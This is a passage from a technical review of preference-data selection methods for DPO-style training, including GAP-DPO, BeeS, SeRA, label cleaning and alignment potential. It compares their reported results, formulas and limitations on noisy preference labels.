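Jin and colleagues tested GAP-DPO on LLaMA2-7B with four datasets: abstracts of academic papers, product reviews, news headlines and Amazon book reviews. They chose the 50 users with enough history and split each user's texts by date, keeping the last tenth for testing. Each prompt could include similar texts from the user's past. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote ten candidates per prompt, and the researchers compared each with the user's own text using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap.

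The main comparison is with DICE, the method from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. DICE pairs the candidate that has the highest implicit reward with the one that has the lowest, without using a judge. CoPE, from Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, uses the user's real text as the chosen answer and the sample with the lowest implicit reward as the rejected one. The table gives scores on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words:

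| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.3667 | 0.4407 | 0.2236 | 0.3079 |
| Supervised, with extra weights for each user | 0.3753 | 0.4597 | 0.2268 | 0.3386 |
| DPO, real text against a random sample | 0.2492 | 0.3269 | 0.1641 | 0.3320 |
| CoPE, simplified | 0.2359 | 0.3921 | 0.1116 | 0.3412 |
| DICE, simplified | 0.4173 | 0.4637 | 0.1957 | 0.3394 |
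| Utility gap (no gate) | 0.4478 | 0.4964 | 0.2512 | 0.3829 |
| Error-gated utility gap | 0.4482 | 0.4987 | 0.2644 | 0.3856 |

The gated rule has the highest score on all four datasets, but the gate contributes little. The ungated rule achieves 99% of the gain over DICE on abstracts, 93% on product reviews, 81% on headlines and 94% on book reviews. Most of the improvement over DICE therefore comes from replacing the model's implicit reward with an external score.

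On book reviews, the gate slightly lowered the other two measures, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Jin and colleagues also compared the two rules in models with extra weights for each user, and in a test that used other users' reviews as negatives. The gated rule scored higher in 17 of the paper's 24 comparisons. Headlines account for six of those 17 and for the largest differences, but headlines average about ten words, so a single matching word changes the score considerably. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs, so differences such as 0.0004 on abstracts are impossible to interpret.

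A sensitivity test also suggests that the gate has little effect. Jin and colleagues varied the β inside the gate while keeping the training β fixed, and scores changed only slightly, even though a gate β of 0 would switch the gate off. Sampling new candidates after each epoch (one pass through the data) brought no clear advantage either, although an updated model's errors should be more informative than those of a model with no preference training.

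Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer one possible explanation. When they kept the chosen answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, DPO's performance changed little, whereas better chosen answers consistently improved it. In the invented example, the gate replaces D with C as the rejected answer but leaves A as the chosen one. If the gate usually changes only the rejected answer, we should expect only a small effect. *Finding the Sweet Spot* found that the rejected answer did matter, but mostly at the extremes.

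The paper's evidence for personalization divergence is indirect. DPO with real texts as chosen answers scored below the supervised model on three of the four datasets, and DICE scored below it on headlines. These results fit the idea that preference training can make personalized text worse. But the paper does not show that the DPO loss improved while quality fell, and poor training pairs or settings could also explain the low scores.

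### Selecting and evaluating with ROUGE

The utility gap and its gated version select training pairs with ROUGE, which is also used to evaluate the results. The model has not seen the test texts, but unlike the models trained with DICE and CoPE, it has trained on pairs chosen to raise ROUGE. The selection score also comes from the user's real text. A developer with only a reward model would have a less direct signal, and the gain over DICE might be smaller.

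Pombal and colleagues trained translation models on data chosen by three different metrics, and each model scored highest on the metric that had selected its data. The model trained on XCOMET's selection came first on XCOMET but last of the three on COMET. Selected data still beat random data on most metrics, so the improvement over the supervised model may well be real here too, but the size of the lead over DICE is less reliable.

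METEOR also measures overlap with the same real text, so it is not an independent check. Even so, the gated rule does not always keep its lead on METEOR. On book reviews, it scored 0.2987, below DPO with real texts (0.3137) and CoPE (0.3106).

Word overlap is also a limited measure of whether a text sounds like its author. A user could have written many different reviews of the same book, and ROUGE gives little credit to those whose words differ from the review the user actually wrote. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) found that rank correlations between ROUGE-L and human ratings ranged from −0.244 to 0.167 on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Those tasks did not involve personal style, but the low correlations are a reason not to treat ROUGE as a substitute for readers.

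Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate five abstracts from 0 to 10 for similarity to the original. The gated rule averaged 8.4, the ungated rule 8.0, the supervised model 6.6 and DICE 5.2. These ratings support the advantage over DICE with a different kind of judge. But five hand-picked examples are too few to show which of the two rules is better, and the supervised model's average is low mainly because it scored 1 on one abstract. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) follows a better procedure. It reserves one metric for selecting translations, evaluates them with several others, and adds human ratings for one language pair.

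The simplified baselines make the comparison even harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues started from a supervised model and kept only DICE's method of forming pairs, whereas the published version starts from a DPO-trained model, penalises long answers and mixes in some of the original preference data. DICE's developers describe the last two steps as critical. Without the length penalty, their chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

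They also left out CoPE's training for individual users. In Bu and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B, the full method beat both supervised baselines on all five tasks. The simplified version fell below both on three of the four datasets. The comparison between the gated and ungated rules avoids these problems because both rules start from the same model and use the same external score.

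## The case for dropping pairs on which the signals disagree

When the judge and the policy disagree on a pair, the judge's label may be wrong. In the pair from SimPO's data, a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, and training on such a pair teaches the policy to prefer a worse answer. CRPO and GAP-DPO instead treat the disagreement as the policy's mistake, which training should correct. Developers should drop pairs with strong disagreement if most of them have bad labels.

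Deng and colleagues based a selection method on this view, BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection). It favours pairs whose label agrees with both an external reward model and the implicit reward of a small language model.

### Labels that came with the data

Most of the BeeS experiments use ready-made datasets, which changes what a conflict means. In CRPO, the judge's scores decide which answer is labelled as chosen, so the judge margin is never negative and only the model can disagree. In a ready-made dataset, a person or another model has already labelled each pair. A negative judge margin means the judge prefers the answer labelled as rejected, and a negative model margin means the model does. Either signal can contradict the label, and sometimes both do.

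Contradicted labels are common. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the answer labeled as better received the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth had fewer contradictions, but it contains only programming tasks, where errors are easier to spot. Some of the contradicted labels may not be wrong, since the two answers in a pair can be nearly identical.

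### How noise shrinks what a model learns

Deng and colleagues support their method with a simplified model of rewards. A pre-trained network describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, except that an error ζ shifts the margin between the two answers:

$$P(\text{the label favours } y_w) = \sigma\big(\langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle + \zeta\big)$$

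Here Δφ is the difference between the two answers' features, ω\* is the true set of weights, and the angle brackets denote the weighted sum.

Suppose the true margin is 2, so that 88% of labels should favour the better answer. If the error ζ is +2 half the time and −2 the other half, the share is 98% in the first case and 50% in the second, which averages 74%. A model that fits these labels learns a margin of about 1.05, roughly half the true one. The errors average zero, but the logistic curve flattens towards the top, so a positive error raises the share less than a negative error lowers it. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. With extremely large errors, the labels become coin flips and the learned weights approach zero.

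Selecting pairs with large measured margins has the opposite effect, which Deng and colleagues call parameter inflation. The measured margin includes the error, so the selected pairs tend to have positive errors. If a developer kept only the pairs with an error of +2, the model would learn a margin of 4. Deng and colleagues argue that inflation can offset shrinkage. They also argue that if no contradictory labels remain, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training needs early stopping or some other restraint.

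The argument shows that the two effects act in opposite directions, but not that they cancel. In the example, the learned margin goes from half its true value to twice that value. Shrinkage alone is also a mild problem. If noise halves every weight, the model still ranks all answers in the same order, and halving β would restore the size of the policy's changes.

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 did help in one of their experiments, where 3,000 selected pairs gave about the same performance as a full dataset 20 times as large. But in other runs with the same β, models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points.

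Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. If labellers tend to favour long answers, the model learns to rank longer answers higher. The shrinkage argument doesn't cover this case because it applies only to errors that are unrelated to the answers.

### Combining two margins into one probability

Deng and colleagues found that, in other datasets as in UltraFeedback, judge margins correlate weakly with implicit-reward margins, but the implicit-reward margins of two model sizes correlate strongly with each other. Two judges can also disagree. Many of the pairs with the widest margins under one strong reward model were ambiguous under a second reward model with similar benchmark results.

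Deng and colleagues conclude that a reliable estimate needs both kinds of margin. But the two signals would also correlate weakly if one of them were mostly noise, so the case for combining them depends on the training results.

BeeS has three steps. The first trains a small model with DPO on a random sample of the pairs. In the main experiments, this was Llama-3.2-3B, trained on 2,000 pairs. The second step computes a judge margin and an implicit-reward margin for every pair in the dataset. (Deng and colleagues leave β out of the implicit reward, which changes only its scale.)

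The third step turns each margin *m* into a probability that the label is right. It cuts off values below a lower limit *L* or above an upper limit *U*, then maps the range between them onto 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{\min(\max(m, L),\, U) - L}{U - L}$$

It then combines the two probabilities:

$$P = \frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_1\,p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

This is Bayes' rule for two signals that are independent given the correct label, assuming both labels were equally likely beforehand. Two signals at 0.7 combine to give 0.845, while signals at 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.692. A signal at 0.5 leaves the other unchanged.

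To apply the formula to the invented example, let judge margins run from −1 to 1 and implicit-reward margins from −4 to 4:

| Chosen and rejected | Judge margin | Probability from judge | Implicit-reward margin | Probability from model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.60 | 0.800 | +3 | 0.875 | 0.966 |
| A and D | 0.70 | 0.850 | +1 | 0.625 | 0.904 |
| C and D | 0.25 | 0.625 | +2 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
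| B and C | 0.35 | 0.675 | +1 | 0.625 | 0.776 |
| A and C | 0.45 | 0.725 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.613 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.550 | −2 | 0.250 | 0.289 |

BeeS ranks B and D first, while GAP-DPO ranks them last because the model already has them in the right order. A and C, which CRPO and GAP-DPO both select, come fifth.

With these symmetrical limits, a conflict lowers a pair's rank but does not rule the pair out. Deng and colleagues used stricter limits, setting *L* to −2 for both signals and choosing *U* from the data so that few margins exceed it. Any margin of −2 or less then has a probability of 0, which makes the combined probability 0 too, unless the other signal is at its upper limit, where the formula is undefined. If the implicit-reward limits in the example were −2 and 4, the value for A and C would fall from 0.613 to 0.345.

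These limits also make a signal that favours neither response count as evidence against the label. If *U* is 10, for example, a margin of 0 becomes a probability of 0.17. Much of the method's strictness therefore comes from the choice of limits rather than from Bayes' rule.

### Training on contradicted labels

To test each signal, Deng and colleagues sorted three datasets by margin and trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from the top, the middle or the bottom. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, HH contains conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback contains answers to a wide range of prompts. The labels stayed as they were, even when a signal contradicted them. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent:

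| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Judge margin, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Judge margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Judge margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit-reward margin, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit-reward margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit-reward margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
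| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit-reward margins lowered win rates by 27 to 52 points across the three datasets, compared with training on random pairs. The small model had learned from 2,000 random pairs, so the labels of these pairs contradict the general pattern in the rest of the dataset. The judge was less consistent at finding harmful pairs. On HH, the pairs it scored most negative lowered the win rate by only 14.5 points, and the pairs it scored most positive did slightly worse than random pairs. Deng and colleagues suggest that HH's conversations differ from the judge's training data.

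On HH, the implicit-reward margin alone also beat BeeS, by 92.25% to 90.25%. With 400 test prompts, a two-point difference could easily be chance, but the judge's scores clearly added nothing there. On UltraFeedback, BeeS was only half a point ahead of the judge margin alone. Combining the signals clearly helped only on TL;DR, where BeeS reached 83.25%. That result is hard to explain, because selecting pairs only for the most positive implicit-reward margins had produced a worse model than random selection. Deng and colleagues ran each experiment once, so they can't show whether the result would recur.

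These results are good evidence that pairs with a strongly negative margin often have harmful labels. They are weaker evidence about disagreement between judge and model, because each group is based on only one signal. No group isolates the pairs CRPO targets, on which the judge's scores clearly support the label and the model's log-probabilities clearly contradict it.

Pairs with near-zero margins did worse than random selection in all six cases. In contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit-reward gap to find difficult pairs and reports better results from them than from a margin-based selection method. Alignment potential, a score that is higher for pairs with a wide judge margin and a small implicit-reward margin, also conflicts with the BeeS approach.

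Deng and colleagues also found that models learned the most negative pairs as quickly as the most positive ones, while the loss on near-zero pairs levelled off at a higher value. A loss that falls quickly during training therefore does not show that the labels are right. A high loss before training, which CRPO treats as a sign of a useful pair, is also unreliable because a bad label can cause it too.

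### A tenth of the data, and repeated rounds

A larger experiment used 6,000 pairs, about 10% of each dataset, to train base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. One dataset was UltraFeedback. The other, Llama-UltraFeedback, has answers sampled from the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, with labels from PairRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, base | Llama-UltraFeedback, instruct |
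|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
| Judge margin | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Implicit-reward margin | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
| BeeS | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |
| All pairs | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |

BeeS came first in every column and beat the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points with a tenth of the pairs. But its lead over the better single signal was only 0.2 to 1.3 points, which could be due to chance on a benchmark of 805 questions. The implicit reward was better on answers written by other models, and the judge was better on Llama's own answers, so the main benefit of combining the signals may be that a developer doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. In the last column, which is closest to the case where a developer samples candidates from the policy, the judge margin alone gained 3.6 points over random selection,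 and adding the implicit reward gained another 1.3.

Selection also helped other models. With 10% of the data, Mistral-7B scored 26.0% instead of 18.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 46.2% instead of 39.7%. Qwen-2.5-14B's score barely changed, at 50.2% compared with 50.0%, although its raw win rate rose by about three points.

In the last test, the policy wrote new answers in each of three rounds, and a reward model picked the best and worst of five answers for each of 20,000 prompts. BeeS kept 5,000 of these pairs per round. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.5% with the selected pairs and 44.5% with every pair. The paper's introduction swaps the 48.5% with the raw win rate of 55.0%. The base version reached 32.3% with the selected pairs and 29.0% with every pair, although selection had been slightly behind after the first round.

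Here the judge did create the labels, so a negative implicit-reward margin meant that the judge and the model disagreed. But Deng and colleagues compared BeeS only with keeping all 20,000 pairs. Keeping the 5,000 with the widest judge margins might have worked just as well.

### SeRA: selection without a judge

*SeRA* (Self-Reviewing and Alignment; Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) used the policy's own implicit reward and no external judge. It has three rounds. In the first, the policy trains on the whole dataset with ordinary DPO. In each later round, SeRA computes an implicit-reward margin for every pair, keeps the top 70%, and replaces the rest with the widest-margin pairs from a newly generated set. For each new pair, the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and SeRA pairs the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards.

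After every round, the updated policy becomes the new reference model, so the implicit reward measures only the change from the latest round. From the third round on, SeRA averages this reward with the one from the round before, weighted 70 to 30, so that a bias from one round has less influence.

The policy has already trained on the labels it is used to check, so it could have memorised the wrong ones. BeeS mostly avoids this problem because its small model is trained on only 2,000 pairs. Ko and colleagues rely on earlier findings that neural networks learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions. If this holds, a mislabelled pair still has a low margin after one pass through the data.

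They tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in random UltraFeedback pairs and training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Claude 3 compared the results with the model before preference training on AlpacaEval's questions:

| Method | Original labels | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.1% | 50.2% | 48.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 64.5% | 57.0% | 47.8% |
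| IPO | 54.1% | 67.6% | 57.9% |
| SeRA | 74.2% | 71.2% | 66.1% |

SeRA lost 8 points when 40% of the labels were swapped, while iterative DPO lost 17. This is impressive because even a perfect rule that keeps 70% of such a dataset would leave swapped labels on one in seven of the remaining pairs. But IPO scored much higher with 20% of its labels swapped than with none, which suggests that chance or training settings affect these figures considerably.

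SeRA's new pairs account for some of its advantage. When Ko and colleagues tested selection alone, it scored 65.4% on HH and 61.0% on TL;DR, compared with 63.0% and 59.6% for iterative DPO. Adding the new pairs raised the scores to 66.1% and 62.7%. The advantage also depended on the model. With Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval's questions, SeRA scored 86.9%, slightly below iterative DPO's 89.0%, though a version with many more self-made pairs reached 92.7%.

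Different models mostly selected the same pairs. Ko and colleagues measured overlap as the number of pairs in both selections divided by the number in either, and found an overlap of at least 0.83 between models. Two random selections of 70% of the pairs would overlap by about 0.54. Implicit-reward margins thus reflect something stable about the data, as Deng and colleagues also found, but not necessarily quality as a judge would measure it. In a model trained on all pairs, the gap between GPT-4's scores explained only 7% of the variation in implicit-reward margins.

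Length may be part of the explanation. In a model trained without selection, the length of the chosen answer explained 13% of the variation in its implicit reward. With SeRA's selection, that share fell to 8%, while selecting by GPT-4's scores raised it to 16%. Dropping pairs with low margins seems to reduce the influence of length, at least in this small model.

### Dropping, flipping or down-weighting

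If a conflict means that the label is backwards, swapping the two answers would be better than dropping the pair. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest support for their labels harmed a reward model, and that flipping those labels helped. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on human labels, then flipped the labels that the model contradicted, which were 25% in HH and 20% in TL;DR. DPO worked better with the flipped labels than with the originals.

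Both compared flipping with leaving the labels alone. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, also compared it with removal, in a test of 13 cleaning methods. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model that none of the cleaning methods had used. The table gives average scores for some of the methods:

| Treatment of suspect pairs | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
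|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Removed if most of six reward models object | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flipped if most of six reward models object | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Removed if GPT-4o objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Removed if reward models trained on the same data give a low margin | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |

Removing the pairs flagged by majority vote improved all four datasets, but flipping their labels made three of them worse than no cleaning. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and 50 that had passed. Many of the flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is likely to be good, so swapping them doesn't help. Some flagged pairs were also labeled correctly, and flipping would make those labels wrong.

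The method in the last row is the most similar to selection by implicit reward, because its reward models were also trained on the labels they checked. It was much less effective than the vote, even though Yeh and Li picked the best of four removal rates for it. A developer who suspects bad labels may get better results from several independent judges than from the policy.

Removing pairs can also discard useful examples. Djuhera and colleagues first combined the five datasets by keeping only pairs that had good prompts and whose labels agreed with the reward model's scores. For one of their two main models, this mixture barely beat the best single dataset (54.2 against 54.0 on average), partly because the filter had removed too many instruction-following examples. Adding back 20,000 selected pairs raised the average to 56.0.

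Two methods from 2026 keep suspect pairs but change their influence during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, it is backwards, or the answers are about equally good. The division depends on how far the pair's implicit-reward margin is above or below the current average. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%.

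*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every pair a reliability between 0 and 1. A pair keeps its full weight if the model's preference matches the label or contradicts it only mildly. For stronger contradictions, the method lowers the weight and can eventually reverse the label. In the paper's experiments, the win rate did not fall as the share of deliberately swapped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

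They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Preferences vary, so an unusual label can be genuine. Suppose that swapped and correct labels are equally common and that the true margin *d* between two answers is known exactly. Anyone trying to tell from a single label whether it has been swapped will still be wrong with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

This is 27% for a margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 3.

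Under the same model, if 20% of labels are swapped, a label that contradicts a margin of 1 has a 40% chance of being swapped, and one that contradicts a margin of 3 has an 83% chance. The chance is 50% at a margin of about 1.4. Below that margin, a conflicting label is more likely to be a genuine preference than a swapped label, so a rule that drops every disagreement pair would discard many good ones.

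These calculations assume that the model's margin is correct, and most of the tests used randomly swapped labels. Random errors are the easiest kind for a model to detect, because the correct labels still form a clear pattern. When one judge labels every pair, its errors also follow patterns. An implicit reward learned from those labels may pick up the same errors, and the two signals would then agree on mislabeled pairs.

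## The case for pairs on which the judge is decided and the model is not

Selecting pairs on which the judge and the policy disagree picks up the judge's worst mistakes along with the policy's, while dropping those pairs leaves many that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Huang and colleagues try to avoid both problems by selecting pairs whose judge scores are far apart but whose answers are about equally probable under the policy. The policy still has something to learn from such a pair, and it shows no strong preference that would cast doubt on the judge's label.

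Some researchers had improved models by selecting pairs with wide judge margins, and others by selecting pairs with narrow model margins. Combining the two rules was meant to reconcile this earlier work, since the rules often contradict each other. For example, one pair in SimPO's data is about whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. The chosen answer leads by 6.9 points under the reward model and by 6.3 under the policy, so the pair is excellent by the first rule and poor by the second.

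### Three versions of the metric

Huang and colleagues reach their metric in three steps, each of which compares the judge margin, Δ_r, with the model margin, Δ_m. The first step follows from the DPO derivation. If the judge's scores serve as rewards, the ideal policy's implicit-reward margin equals the judge margin. The distance between the current policy and the ideal one on a pair is therefore

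$$M_1 = |\Delta_r - \Delta_m|$$

M₁ is high if the policy ranks the answers in the wrong order or separates them too little, but also if it separates them too much. Training can't correct the last of these, because the DPO and SimPO losses only ever push the chosen answer further ahead. The second version therefore drops the absolute value:

$$M_+ = \Delta_r - \Delta_m$$

A pair now has a negative score if the policy already separates its two answers more widely than the judge does. M₊ is highest when the judge strongly prefers one answer and the policy strongly prefers the other. It is closely related to CR+, the score used in CRPO, and the two would rank all pairs identically if M₊ used sequence log-probabilities and a β of 1/*K*.

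The third version, alignment potential, takes the size of each margin separately:

$$M_{AP} = |\Delta_r| - |\Delta_m|$$

When the judge supplies the labels, its margin is never negative, so M_AP equals M₊ on every pair that the policy ranks correctly. On a pair where the policy disagrees with the judge, M_AP is lower than M₊ by twice the size of the model margin.

Before preference training, every implicit reward is zero, and all three metrics reduce to the judge margin. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the model margin by per-token log-probability, multiplied by β. This makes selection possible before training starts, but the measure follows less closely from the derivation, because DPO does not imply that the ideal policy's per-token log-probabilities should differ by exactly the judge margin.

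The table applies the metrics to the invented example, with per-token log-probability and β at 1:

| Chosen and rejected | Judge margin | Model margin | M₁ | M₊ | M_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | −0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.45 | −0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.35 |
| A and D | 0.70 | +0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.35 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| B and D | 0.60 | +1.2 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
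| C and D | 0.25 | +1.4 | 1.15 | −1.15 | −1.15 |

M₊ selects A and C, the pair with the sharpest conflict, as CRPO does. M_AP selects B and C, which it ranks just above A and D. B and C are also a disagreement pair, but the policy prefers C only slightly, and M_AP can still select a pair when the conflict is mild.

The result depends on β. Below 0.875, M_AP prefers A and D, which is also the best-against-worst choice. As β approaches zero, the ranking becomes that of the judge margin alone, and for a very large β only the smallness of the model margin matters. To make the setting easier to choose, Huang and colleagues divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and weight the model's term by a new constant, α:

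$$M_{AP} = \frac{|\Delta_r|}{\sigma_r} - \alpha\,\frac{|\Delta_m|}{\sigma_m}$$

Huang and colleagues considered five values of α, from 0.25 to 5, and used 1 and 2.5. If the six pairs above were the whole dataset, the rule would pick A and D at an α of 1, and B and C at 2.5, where the policy's indecision counts considerably more than the judge's decisiveness. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes M_AP as a method based on margins rather than on a model's uncertainty, but at such settings it is based at least as much on uncertainty.

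### A wrong answer from the plot of *Zulu Dawn*

The last step is there because of the mislabelled pair from SimPO's data. The prompt contains part of the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn* and asks what Zulu soldiers are called. It also tells the model to output "No answer" if the question is unanswerable. The plot never mentions the name. One answer points this out and correctly ends with "No answer". The other is just "Impis".

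The reward model scored "Impis" at 11.2 and the correct answer at 5.0, a judge margin of 6.2. "Impi" is a real word for a body of Zulu warriors, which may explain the high score. The policy's scaled per-token log-probability was −8.9 for "Impis" and −3.4 for the correct answer, a model margin of −5.5. M₊ is therefore 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, but M_AP is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset average of about 1.3.

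The example is weaker evidence of the policy's good judgement than it looks. In this pair and the Tabasco pair, the per-token measure strongly favours a full sentence over a reply of one word or one digit. The policy may simply tend to answer at length, in which case it was right about the Zulu question by luck.

In a broader check, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from the top 10% by M₊ and the top 10% by M_AP, and used GPT-4 to judge which answer in each pair was better. GPT-4's choice matched the reward model's label notably more often on the pairs selected by M_AP, in both the Gemma and Llama versions of SimPO's data. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but a match makes a bad label less likely.

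The check shows that M_AP excludes noise that M₊ includes. But M₊ favors contradictions, so it is easy to outperform on this test. A comparison with pairs selected by judge margin alone would have been more informative, because most developers would otherwise use that rule. The paper's training experiments also leave out M₊, so they don't show whether the extra noise makes the trained model worse.

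M_AP also has a drawback, because it does not distinguish strong agreement between the judge and the policy from strong conflict. The Tabasco pair scores 6.9 − 6.3 = 0.6, almost the same as the Zulu pair's 0.7. A low score makes sense for both, since the policy has little left to learn from the first and the second has a wrong label. But if the judge had been right about the Zulu question and the policy wrong, the two margins could have been the same, and M_AP would have rejected a pair that corrects a serious error.

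Taking absolute values can also hide a conflict between the judge and the model. In a third example, a user proposes a sentence game, and both answers accept. The judge margin is 0.7 and the model margin is −0.8, which gives an M_AP of −0.1. Huang and colleagues describe the model's preference as already aligned with the data, although the model slightly prefers the rejected answer. The mistake does no harm here because the two replies are nearly identical.

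### Results on existing and self-generated pairs

Huang and colleagues ran their main comparison of metrics on SimPO's datasets, which contain about 60,000 pairs each. They kept the top 40% of pairs by each metric and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on them with the SimPO loss. M_AP came first on every benchmark, ahead of the widest judge margins, the narrowest model margins and a random 40%. Compared with random selection, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with more difficult prompts, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. M_AP also came first when they used a different judge, PairRM, and when they replaced SimPO with DPO.

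These datasets contain one pair per prompt, so M_AP determines which prompts to train on. CRPO and GAP-DPO instead choose among several answers to the same prompt, as in the invented example.

The second set of experiments used prompts that the model had written. Starting with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, Huang and colleagues had the model rewrite them, mostly into harder versions, and answer each new prompt five times. The reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst answers. This procedure comes from an earlier method called eva, which selects by judge margin. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the original 10,000 pairs plus 10,000 more:

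| Additional pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.80 | 28.45 | 54.00 | 56.90 |
| From more UltraFeedback prompts | 42.67 | 35.75 | 62.56 | 66.43 |
| From rewritten prompts, widest judge margins | 39.97 | 41.12 | 63.32 | 66.78 |
| From rewritten prompts, highest M_AP | 42.82 | 43.76 | 63.88 | 66.85 |

M_AP has the best result in each column. For Llama, its lead over the judge margin is nearly 3 points, but for Gemma it is only 0.6 with DPO and 0.1 with SimPO. On Arena-Hard, the leads are 4.0 and 2.0 points for Llama, and 0.6 and −0.1 for Gemma. The number of pairs made a much larger difference. Adding ordinary UltraFeedback prompts raised the win rate by 7 to 13 points.

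The original version of eva selects before rewriting, so nothing filters the final pairs. With this order, M_AP still beat the judge margin in all four columns. Ordinary UltraFeedback prompts did better than either on AlpacaEval 2 in three of the four, but M_AP stayed ahead on Arena-Hard.

Selection also reduced the number of pairs needed. Gemma trained on 30,000 selected pairs scored 2.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 points higher on Arena-Hard than Gemma trained on the full set of about 60,000. Using fewer pairs saves training time but doesn't reduce the work of building the full set, since someone has to generate and score every candidate pair before M_AP can rank it.

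One reason for caution is that M_AP has a setting its rivals lack, α, which balances the two margins. In these experiments α was 5 for Llama and 2.5 for Gemma, but 0.5 in the test with 30,000 pairs. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune it as a limitation. If the best value really varies tenfold, a developer who picks one in advance may see smaller gains.

### What the convergence theorem proves

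Huang and colleagues also prove that a selective rule can reach a given accuracy in fewer than half the training steps that random selection needs. The theorem is about M₁, not M_AP. It assumes a simplified setting in which every answer has its own adjustable parameter, the reference model gives all *n* answers the same probability, the judge's scores are correct, and each step uses the best possible learning rate.

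Let *e_i* be the implicit reward of answer *i* minus the judge's score for it. The policy is ideal when all these values are equal, so their variance, *V*, measures how far it still has to go. In this setting, one training step on a pair replaces the two answers' values with their average. This lowers the variance by

$$\frac{(e_i - e_j)^2}{2n}$$

M₁ is the absolute difference between *e_i* and *e_j*. The squared difference averages 2*V* for a random pair and is at least 4*V* for the pair with the highest M₁. Selecting by M₁ therefore reduces the variance at least twice as fast as random selection. In a simulation with ten answers, random selection needed about six times as many steps as selection by M₁ to reach the same error.

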